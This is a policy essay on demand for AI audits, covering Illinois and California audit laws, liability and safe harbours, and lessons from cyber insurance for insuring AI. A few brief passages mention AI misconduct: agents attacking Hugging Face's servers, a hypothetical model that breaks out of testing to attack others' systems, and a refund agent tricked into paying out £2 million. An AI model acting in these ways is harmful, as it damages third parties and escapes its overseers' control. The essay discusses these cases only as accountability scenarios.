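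Governments could do more to create steady demand than they have. They buy a lot of software, and a purchasing rule kept the Common Criteria laboratories in business. The failure of the Orange Book shows the limits of such rules. They work only if the government refuses products that don't comply, including ones its staff badly want, and under the Orange Book agencies usually made exceptions. The temptation to make exceptions would be greater with AI, since only a few companies make the best models.

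Illinois's law may also help private buyers, though lawmakers perhaps didn't have that in mind. From 2028 the bank with the refund agent will be able to download, for free, a redacted audit of the developer whose model the agent uses. Its staff might ask the agent's seller about a monitoring gap mentioned in the report, or choose a seller that uses another model. DLA Piper thinks it remains to be seen whether the public reports will affect companies that build products on these models. If buyers start comparing the reports, developers will want good ones for commercial reasons, and the audits may go deeper than the law requires. Developers will buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law if nobody reads them.

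### How to tell whether demand will last

The number of announcements is a poor guide to demand. Six companies should have hired auditors by New Year, and California should have a registry by 2029, but a registry lists people who want the work, so it doesn't measure demand for it.

A better test is whether the six companies renew. If a developer hires an auditor in December 2026 and, after a year without a famous incident, hires one again for 2028 with at least as much access, it is buying something it wants or can't avoid. It would be a bad sign if the scope were narrower the second time, even for the same fee, or if the developer published a new framework with fewer promises shortly before the auditors were due.

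To gauge demand for assurance among the thousands of companies that merely use AI, someone could repeat the National Academies' count of how many government tenders required products to follow security standards. A researcher could review 30 recent tenders for AI systems, half from governments and half from banks and hospitals, in a few weeks. The researcher should record how many call for an outside assessment, how many specify a standard and, most importantly, how often a bidder without an assessment report loses the contract.

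## Does liability make audits worth buying?

A company might buy an audit that no law or customer requires, because paying for the harm its AI causes would cost more than paying an auditor. This applies only if the company would have to pay for the harm, and often it wouldn't.

### Four ways to make a company pay

Suppose an update makes the bank's refund agent reject every fraud claim for a week. Customers lose money, and some want compensation.

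The customers could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". A seller that had hired an auditor and followed the advice could use the report to show that it had been careful. But the customers have no contract with the seller or the frontier developer, and American courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger, so most customers would have to claim from the bank.

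Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In the EU, victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, so an audit doesn't excuse the manufacturer if a defect still hurts someone. But an audit can pay for itself by finding the defect before it causes harm.

The bank could claim compensation from the seller under their contract. This is the most predictable route, since the two sides decide in advance who pays for what. But software contracts usually cap the seller's total liability, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $400,000 a year for the agent and loses $10 million, it will bear nearly all of the loss itself. The bank therefore has good reason to check the agent before signing, and the seller has much less.

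Regulators can also impose penalties, even if no victim ever goes to court. In Illinois the penalties for breaking the frontier AI law stop at $3 million, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law firm Akerman points out that victims can't sue under the law itself, but might try to use a violation to support some other claim. In Europe, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine frontier developers on 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

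### When an audit pays for itself

The figures in this example are invented. An AI company has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $10 million in repairs and lost business. A yearly audit and the fixes it prompts would cost $80,000 and cut the chance to 1.5%.

Accidents cost the company an average of $200,000 a year (2% of $10 million) without the audit and $150,000 with it. The company would spend $80,000 to save $50,000, so it wouldn't buy the audit if it cared only about money.

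Now suppose the company also has to pay $20 million for the harm that the same accident does to other people.

| | Accident costs the company $10 million | Accident costs the company $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss without the audit (2%) | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Average yearly loss with the audit (1.5%) | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Saving | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Saving minus the $80,000 cost | −$30,000 | $70,000 |

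The audit breaks even when an accident costs the company $16 million. It prevents the same accidents in both columns, but in the first, most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the audit.

Victims don't always win real lawsuits. If they won only a quarter of them, the extra $20 million would shrink to $5 million on average, and the audit would save $75,000, slightly less than it costs. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. A start-up worth $12 million can't pay out $30 million, so the audit saves its owners at most $60,000.

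The threat of lawsuits alone can't make developers careful enough about the frontier risks that people worry about most. Illinois's law concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and even the richest developers couldn't pay for the worst of these.

### How security grew while software makers escaped liability

People sometimes argue that AI assurance doesn't need liability because information security managed without it. Software licences typically disclaim responsibility for security flaws, and customers who lost money to one rarely recovered it from the software's maker. As late as 2023, the White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software makers liable for insecure products. According to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, a US government report on AI accountability, the strategy also recommended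 safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some liability if it meets set conditions.

The claim about software makers is mostly right, but the companies that held the data did bear costs as security grew. Breach notification laws forced them to disclose breaches, card companies could fine merchants through their banks, and regulators could investigate.

After a breach, the data broker ChoicePoint reached a 2006 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required it to hire an outside security assessor every two years until 2026. This created twenty years of work for assessors, although the regulator had to order it. The commission has put similar terms into many later settlements.

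The resulting security industry mostly checks organisations. Product evaluation, first under the Orange Book and then under the Common Criteria, stayed small, probably in part because a software maker that isn't liable for flaws has less reason to pay a laboratory to look for them.

If AI liability also falls on the companies that use the technology, it will mainly lead to audits of those companies. A bank will check its refund agent and ask the seller for a report, while the frontier developer is protected by the terms of its contract. But developers are more exposed than the old software makers were in some ways. They run their models on their own computers, hold a lot of customers' data, and can cause damage themselves. California, for example, is now suing OpenAI, which was operating the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

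### Europe's new product liability rules

Europe comes closest to holding AI companies liable the way manufacturers are. The revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault and covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

Three of the directive's rules should interest an AI company that is thinking about an audit, going by Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide:

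- If a victim faces "excessive difficulties" because the technology is so complex, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm.
- Courts can order a company to hand over evidence in a form that people can understand, which may mean organising it specially.
- Companies can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may drop this defence, and Finland does.

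A company with good test records will find it easier to rebut the presumption, but it will also have more records to hand over. If auditors regularly find a certain kind of flaw in chatbots, a chatbot company can hardly argue that nobody could have known to look for it, even if it hired no auditor itself.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or data. A bank that loses money can't claim, nor can a customer who only misses out on a refund. Much of the everyday business of deploying AI therefore falls outside the directive, and the strongest new incentive to buy audits will be for products that can physically or psychologically hurt people, such as medical AI and companion chatbots.

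Countries also have to write the directive into national law. By late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five had taken no known public steps. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because they generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until it is part of national law.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over bringing it back. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

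The case for new rules is strongest for accidents that happen before a product is released. The Product Liability Directive covers products already on the market or in service, so it might not cover a model that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's servers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants an act that covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. An auditor hired because of such a law would need to examine the developer's internal tests as well as its finished models.

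### American lawsuits and bills

In America, lawsuits by families are testing how the law applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and treated the chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT.

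The Florida ruling matters because AI companies had hoped courts would treat chatbot output as speech, which American law strongly protects. But other companies can't learn from a settlement what a court would have considered a safe design. They know they can be sued, but not which precautions would protect them. An auditor could test how a chatbot responds to users who talk about suicide, but could not yet promise that a good result would satisfy a jury.

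According to GovBuddy's *AB 316*, California doesn't let a company that developed, modified or used an AI system defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. An audit might affect the argument about foreseeability, because a company that never looked for a danger will be less convincing when it says it couldn't have foreseen it.

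Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give certain developers of AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers immunity from civil lawsuits. In return, they would have to publish information about their models, but they wouldn't need an auditor. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a few months later, would instead let people sue AI companies under a federal product liability law. A company deciding whether to buy audits for legal reasons has to guess which approach Congress will take, if any.

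### Should an audited company get a safe harbour?

A legislature can make audits much more valuable by giving audited companies some protection in court. A 2018 Ohio law does something similar for security. It gives a hacked company a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001. The company doesn't have to be certified, though a certificate is convenient evidence of conformity.

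California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, originally offered far more generous legal protection. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and certification would have been a complete defence if the AI injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

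Supporters of the bill had some reasonable arguments. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* says the bill would reward companies for acting early instead of relying on lawsuits to settle what they should have done. Developers would know what the law expected of them. Academics and civil society experts who backed the bill thought independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. A small developer might also welcome a clear list of precautions, because it can't afford years of litigation to find out what counts as reasonable care.

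The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the immunity would make people less careful. They imagined a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't recover anything from the taxi company or the software company. The taxi company would also have a reason not to investigate problems, since ignorance would help it show that it hadn't intended any harm. Certifiers might lower their standards to compete for customers, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their state approval.

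In the invented example, an accident costs the company $10 million of its own money and $20 million in compensation. A certificate that removes the compensation is worth $400,000 a year, even if the certifier finds nothing and the chance of an accident stays at 2%. Once the company has the certificate, the fixes that cut the chance to 1.5% are again worth only $50,000 a year to it. A full safe harbour would therefore create plenty of demand for certificates but hardly any for thorough audits.

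Lawyers for injured consumers added that courts could already take good safety practices into account. In their view, a company could argue that following a certifier's standards was reasonable care, and the victim should be able to respond by showing that the standards were poor.

The legal defence lasted about a month before the bill's author agreed to weaken it, and it did not survive in the final law:

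| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit does for a company that someone sues |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence for developers and users of the AI, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, until contrary evidence overcomes the presumption |
| January 2026 | No legal defence among the bill's listed provisions |
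| Enacted in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Amendments in the summer of 2026 introduced the final wording, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its July hearing. The wording probably changes little, because a judge would usually have let a company mention a relevant audit anyway. The enacted text also makes clear that failing to meet one of the new standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

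Some of the companies that stood to gain were never enthusiastic. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill in 2025, when the bill still offered immunity. The immunity was gone by January 2026. In a Senate floor analysis from that month, TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

The April 2025 compromise is worth reconsidering because a presumption of care gives a company a real benefit for being audited, while a victim who can show that the company ignored a known danger still has a chance. It would work better if the presumption applied only when the audit covered the danger that caused the harm. Otherwise, a chatbot company could pass a cybersecurity audit and then use it in court against the parents of a child whom the chatbot had encouraged to self-harm.

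### A report can help the other side

An audit creates a written record of what the company knew, which a victim's lawyer can use in court. A memo that warned of a danger six months before an accident would be especially strong evidence. NTIA quotes attorneys general from 23 states and territories who want more disclosure about high-risk AI so that people can judge which systems are fair. The same information also makes it easier to sue.

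Suppose the company in the example fixes most of what its auditor finds but doesn't act on one warning, which adds $10 million to what it would pay after any accident. Its average yearly loss with the audit is then 1.5% of $40 million, or $600,000. It would lose the same amount without an audit, so the $80,000 it spends on the audit doesn't reduce its average loss. The rational response is to fix the problem, but a company that isn't sure it will fix everything may prefer to skip the audit.

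Companies also try to keep such reports secret by having their lawyers commission them, but this doesn't always work. After hackers broke into Capital One's systems in 2019, the bank's law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. Communications with in-house lawyers have even less protection in Europe, where many member states don't treat them as privileged, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

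Mandatory audits solve part of this problem. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois can't avoid a written record by not hiring an auditor, but it still has an incentive to choose one who reports the worst findings by phone instead of in writing.

### Can anyone sue the auditor?

An auditor who might have to pay for a bad report has a reason to be careful. Financial auditors faced the question of liability a century ago. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the 1923 balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the balance sheet to make loans, lost its money and sued the accountants.

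In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable for fraud, which might include certifying figures they had no real basis for believing. Later courts in some states allowed a somewhat wider group to sue for negligence, such as a particular lender the auditor knew would rely on the accounts, but mostly did not extend this to the general public.

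Security assessors have faced little legal liability. Savvis had certified that CardSystems, a payment processor, met Visa's security rules. Hackers got into CardSystems' records, and the breach became public in 2005. Merrick Bank, which had relied on the certificate, sued Savvis in 2008 and put its losses at about $16 million. After the 2013 breach at Target, two banks sued the retailer and also named Trustwave, a security firm that they said had assessed it. They soon dropped the case. Neither suit seems to have led to a judgment on how careful a security assessor has to be, and the industry grew without one.

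Auditors also limit their own liability. A SOC 2 report normally includes a paragraph restricting who may use it, which makes it harder for an outsider to claim to have relied on it. Auditors' contracts with clients often cap what the auditor can owe. AI developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, so it is hard to know how those contracts divide the risk.

Under the new Californian laws, bad auditors mostly risk losing work. AB 1405 lets anyone report misconduct by a registered AI auditor, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Complaints about accountants go to the Board of Accountancy. SB 813 requires procedures for suspending verification organisations for reasons including misleading audit reports and conflicts of interest. These measures do not compensate people who relied on a careless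 report.

In their letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked, at least in principle, for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence as well as misconduct. That would make audit reports more trustworthy, but it would also make audits more expensive and deter small firms. Companies that oppose mandatory audits may not object to those drawbacks.

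Developers may take action against evaluators who work without an invitation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The brief proposes a safe harbour for good-faith researchers. This is much easier to justify than the protection in SB 813, because it would encourage people to look for problems without excusing anyone who caused them.

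Cardozo's worry is a practical one for auditors of frontier developers. Illinois will require a lead auditor to sign a report that the developer then publishes in redacted form for anyone to read. If an audit costs $5 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, a firm that had to pay for the disaster would need the fees from two hundred audits to cover it. No sensible firm would accept those terms, though one with few assets might, since it could go bankrupt instead of paying. Capping liability at several times the fee would still hurt a careless auditor, and a serious firm could afford to take the job.

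## Can insurers do for AI what they did for computer security?

A company worried about lawsuits over its AI can pass some of the risk to an insurer. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits because they stand to lose money if the AI does harm. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, has been sold for almost thirty years, and governments and security experts once hoped for much the same from it. Cyber insurers audited many of their first customers, switched to questionnaires as competition grew, and became strict again only after ransomware cost them a lot of money.

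### What an insurer needs to know

Suppose the bank wants insurance for its refund agent. An insurer could make the agent safer in four ways, and each takes different information.

| What the insurer does | Example with the refund agent | Data the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screens applicants | Turns away a bank that lets the agent refund any amount | How each bank runs its agent, from a source the bank can't easily influence |
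| Prices by risk | Charges less if the agent handles only small refunds | How often such agents fail, and what the failures cost |
| Requires controls | Insists that a human approves refunds above £500 | Which controls prevent losses, and whether the bank really uses them |
| Learns from claims | Compares banks that had losses with banks that didn't | Consistent records of failures and of the controls in place at the time |

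Auditors can help with screening and can check whether a control works, so an insurer that took those jobs seriously would create business for them. But they can't tell the insurer how much money a control saves, because estimating that takes years of claims data.

Poor screening leads to adverse selection. If every bank pays the same premium, careful banks subsidize careless ones and start to drop out. Claims per customer then rise, the insurer raises its price, and more careful banks leave.

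### Why cyber insurers stopped auditing

The first internet security policies appeared in 1997. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that AIG, an early seller, gave a 25% discount to customers whose security the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified. One broker sent its own auditors to test clients' networks and say what needed rebuilding. In 2000 an insurer estimated that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

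The insurers knew a lot about their clients but very little about what an attack would cost. AIG's Ty Sagalow wanted to cover denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. His team asked technology executives how often such attacks would happen, and how long recovery would take, compared with a fire. "And of course it was a complete guess," he said later. AI insurers are in a similar position today.

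The guesses were very profitable, which attracted competitors. A company could now pick the insurer with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest demands. Brokers encouraged this because they earn a commission on the premium and gain nothing from a stricter policy. An insurer that insisted on an audit had to pay for it and risked losing the customer. From about 2007, most insurers relied on questionnaires that applicants filled in themselves.

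American insurers have to file many of their policies and prices with state regulators, so researchers can check how insurers set their prices. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings. Insurers had estimated or guessed their prices, copied competitors, or adapted rates from other kinds of insurance. Many charged a flat rate based on expected losses, according to a passage from an earlier version quoted in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017). The more sophisticated formulas included answers from the security questionnaire, but 45% of the formulas did not take security into account at all.

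That last figure comes from Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, a 2020 paper that asked whether insurers really influence their clients' security. They interviewed nine underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, in the Lloyd's of London market. They also drew on Romanosky's study and several others. They looked at five things that people expected insurers to do:

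- Assess security. Insurers did ask, but forms collected only basic technical information, and large clients often answered a few questions in a meeting instead.
- Reward good security with discounts. Underwriters based discounts on a general impression and couldn't say what any one control was worth.
- Write security requirements into contracts. They rarely did. One insurer refused to pay a health system that had left factory settings in place and stopped patching its software, and people in the trade thought the client should have negotiated that clause away.
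- Provide help after an attack. This worked, and all nine underwriters thought it reduced losses.
- Learn from claims. Insurers recorded claims in inconsistent ways, and those with the most data preferred to keep it to themselves.

Woods and Moore also doubt that bigger discounts would help much. A security system usually costs far more than it saves on the premium, so discounts mostly go to companies that already had one. They compare this to cinemas trying to get people into university by selling cheap student tickets.

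The card companies did better because they wrote one standard together and all enforced it, so a shop couldn't switch to a network with looser rules. Woods and Moore think insurers who tried this would probably break competition law. But a regulator could set minimum checks for all insurers, and AI insurers could start with such a rule before they get used to competing by offering shorter forms.

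### What ransomware changed

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. From about 2018, gangs used it to attack companies of every size and demanded larger and larger ransoms. Cyber insurers had mostly failed to predict this.

The loss ratio, which is the cost of claims divided by the premiums for the same period, shows how this affected insurers. At 100%, claims use up all the premiums and leave nothing for salaries and other costs. The figures below cover six of the larger insurers in the American market. Those up to 2022 come from Woods and Wolff, and those for 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators.

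| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% | 49% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% | 36% |
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% | 36% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% | 54% |
| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% | 9% |
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% | 12% |

Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the average loss ratio on cyber insurance for the twenty largest groups rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020. Insurers first responded by charging more. American insurers' cyber premiums rose from $2.8 billion in 2020 to $7.3 billion in 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly.

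Insurers also began to refuse clients who lacked basic protections. Two of the most common demands were multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection and response, software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Allianz turned down an airport partly because staff could log in from outside with only a password, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurers' research body. Clients had little choice but to comply because other insurers had the same requirements.

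Loss ratios mostly fell in 2022. The new requirements may have helped, but Woods and Wolff point out that the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted the gangs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for AI insurance, reports that the best quarter of cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and argues more confidently that careful selection and required controls explain part of the gap. Any ranking by results will put some lucky insurers at the top, but luck is an unlikely explanation for Beazley, which did better than AIG, AXA, Chubb and Travelers in every year in the table. Beazley may simply have safer clients, though.

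Cyber insurance premiums worldwide passed $16 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate reported in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the business has been profitable except during the ransomware surge. But clients are regaining bargaining power. By early 2026 American prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, and the loss ratio for 2025 was 53%, the highest since the surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). If insurers compete for clients by asking fewer questions again, the stricter questioning of 2021 will have lasted only a few years.

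Even at the height of the surge, most insurers were not checking closely. Pain and Romanosky describe a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, which used 2019 to 2022 records from one of the largest American brokers. Riskier companies were more likely to buy cover, as adverse selection would predict. Security scores from firms that scan a company's systems from outside can help predict attacks, but they had no significant effect on who got insurance or what they paid. Companies' own written accounts of their security did affect whether they got cover. Insurers protected themselves mainly by limiting payouts. Ning found no sign that companies became careless once they had insurance, another common worry.

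The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, submitted to the US Treasury by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also says that cyber insurance still relies on self-reporting. It adds that insurers rarely hold clients to their answers when a claim comes in, perhaps because they fear losing customers or losing in court.

Cyber insurance seems to make companies spend more on security. In a survey by Sophos, 76% of companies had invested more in their defences in order to apply for cover. Sophos sells such defences, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the result fits the pattern of spending in the security industry, where far more money goes to products than to audits. AI insurers could likewise help companies that sell monitoring software more than they help auditors.

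### Do insurers know which controls work?

An insurer has to know which controls prevent claims before it can require the right ones. American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024 alone, so they should have a good idea by now of which controls work.

Marsh McLennan, whose businesses include a large insurance broker, matched its clients' claims to their answers on a questionnaire with hundreds of questions. Insurers had most often recommended multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection, and tight control of administrators' accounts. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* found that a different measure did best by a wide margin. This was automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems without relying on staff to remember them. Computer Weekly gives the size of each effect:

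| Control | How many times less likely a successful attack was |
|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 |
| Control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Endpoint detection and response | 2.23 |
| Logging and monitoring | 2.19 |
| Patching serious flaws | 2.19 |

Multi-factor authentication did much worse than insurers expected. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it helped only when a company used it everywhere that mattered, and then it made an attack just 1.4 times less likely.

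Marsh published another study of twelve controls in 2025. Endpoint detection ranked first, followed by logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident response planning, according to Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. Hardening wasn't in the top four, while training, one of the weaker controls in the first study, was third. The two studies may have measured different things, but an insurer that changed its requirements after each one would have confused its clients.

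Daniel Woods, who worked on the two papers above, discussed the conflicting evidence with American regulators in 2024. One study found that multi-factor authentication cut break-ins to individual accounts by 99%, but it ranked last among the controls for reducing claims in the Marsh data (NAIC 2024 minutes). Both findings could be right, because a company may truthfully report using multi-factor authentication and still have one old server without it, and attackers need only one way in. A reinsurance broker's study found that patching speed was the best technical predictor of claims, but that a company's revenue and industry predicted them better than any control.

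Independent assessors could greatly improve this evidence by verifying the answers that clients now give by ticking boxes. For AI, insurers would also need to agree early on what to record after a failure: which model the client used, what permissions it had, and which safeguards were running. Otherwise they could collect data on AI claims for twenty years and still not know whether a safeguard such as human approval of refunds is worth requiring.

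### Insurers start by excluding AI

Most ordinary business insurance policies were written without AI in mind. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for an AI accident without having charged for the risk. Hacking created the same problem, which insurers called "silent cyber". They dealt with it by excluding cyber losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cover.

They have begun to do this with AI. The data company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers and has no connection with the standards body ISO. Its exclusions for generative AI have been available since January 2026, as Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reports. They apply to general liability insurance, which most businesses carry in case they injure someone, damage property or, for example, defame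 a competitor. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage from the business's products and finished work.

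Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how to brace a wall, follows the advice, and the wall falls on a passer-by. Under the broadest version of the exclusion, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay, even though the builder isn't an AI company. The bank's lost refunds would fall under professional liability cover instead, where AI exclusions are also spreading, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

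It is hard to tell how many insurers use the exclusions. In July a lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers were filing them with state regulators but that many had not decided what to do. A month later Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That is few for a country with more than four million policies that include cyber cover. Most insurers still say nothing about AI, so clients don't know whether they are covered until they make a claim. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

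An exclusion gives the builder no reason to hire an auditor, because no audit will bring the cover back. An insurer would have to sell the missing cover and ask for an audit first. In August, Rosanes found no replacement cover among "admitted" products, whose wording and price state regulators have approved. That isn't surprising this early, since the first admitted cyber policy that Romanosky's team found dated from 2007, ten years after cyber insurance began.

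Governments could speed this up. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI, and to require frontier companies that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer that needed a policy to win a government contract would have to satisfy an insurer, and the insurer would probably want evidence from outside the company.

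### The first policies for AI

A few companies already sell insurance specifically for AI, and they examine it more closely than most cyber insurers do.

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. For example, a software company might promise customers that its tool will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. Munich Re examines the tool beforehand and covers the cost if it falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's. It also tests a model first and pays if it later performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company links its cover to AIUC-1 certification.

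The event that triggers payment affects which failures an insurer has reason to look for. Suppose the bank's policy pays if the refund agent agrees with human staff less than 95% of the time in any month. An update makes the agent reject every fraud claim for a week, agreement falls to 80%, and the insurer pays. In another month, a criminal tricks the agent into sending out a single refund of £2 million. The agent still agrees with humans 97% of the time, so the bank gets nothing, even though this failure cost more. An insurer that covers only drops in average accuracy will have no reason to pay an auditor to look for such tricks.

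Computer security companies have offered similar guarantees since 2014, but these never became very important. Woods and Wolff found that the small print often excluded much of the advertised coverage. Rubrik, a backup company, advertised a $5 million warranty, but only customers who stored at least five petabytes of data with it could get that amount. A salesperson for another company proudly told one of the researchers at a conference that the company had never paid a claim.

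AI insurers' technical checks are a good sign, but AIG asked for computer security audits in the 1990s too. The checks will be much harder to keep once a competitor offers customers the same cover after a ten-minute form. They may also weaken if the insurer doing them passes most of the risk to others. Cyber insurers worldwide passed between half and two thirds of their premiums to reinsurers in 2022, along with a share of the losses.

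### When thousands of clients use the same model

Insurance works best when one client's loss doesn't make another's more likely. A hypothetical insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure, can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely have more than 20 claims in a year. It could charge each client $15,000 a year, keep about another $10 million in reserve, and be fairly safe.

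Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and a bad update makes it fail for everyone at once. Each client still has a 1% chance of a loss, so the insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs $1 billion that it can afford to lose. If investors want $50 million a year for putting that much at risk, each client has to pay $50,000 on top of the $10,000 for expected claims. Many clients would rather go without insurance at that price. The insurer could instead offer each client much less cover, as cyber insurers did. At the time of its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had managed to get only $100 million of cover from several insurers combined, and others had turned it away.

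Real AI failures would fall between these extremes, since clients use different models and give them different jobs. But most leading models come from a handful of developers, and cyber insurers already struggle with their clients' dependence on three big cloud companies. Passing the risk to reinsurers doesn't solve the problem, because the reinsurers' other customers depend on the same companies. Five reinsurers take about 62% of the cyber business that insurers pass on.

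An insurer can at least try to find out which of its clients would fail together. The bank may not know which model the seller of its agent uses, or whether the seller's backup runs on the same one, so an assessor could usefully find out. Cyber insurers have often neglected to check for such shared dependencies. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

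The malicious program NotPetya showed how expensive linked losses can be. In June 2017 it spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion didn't apply to an attack like this on a company far from any fighting. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

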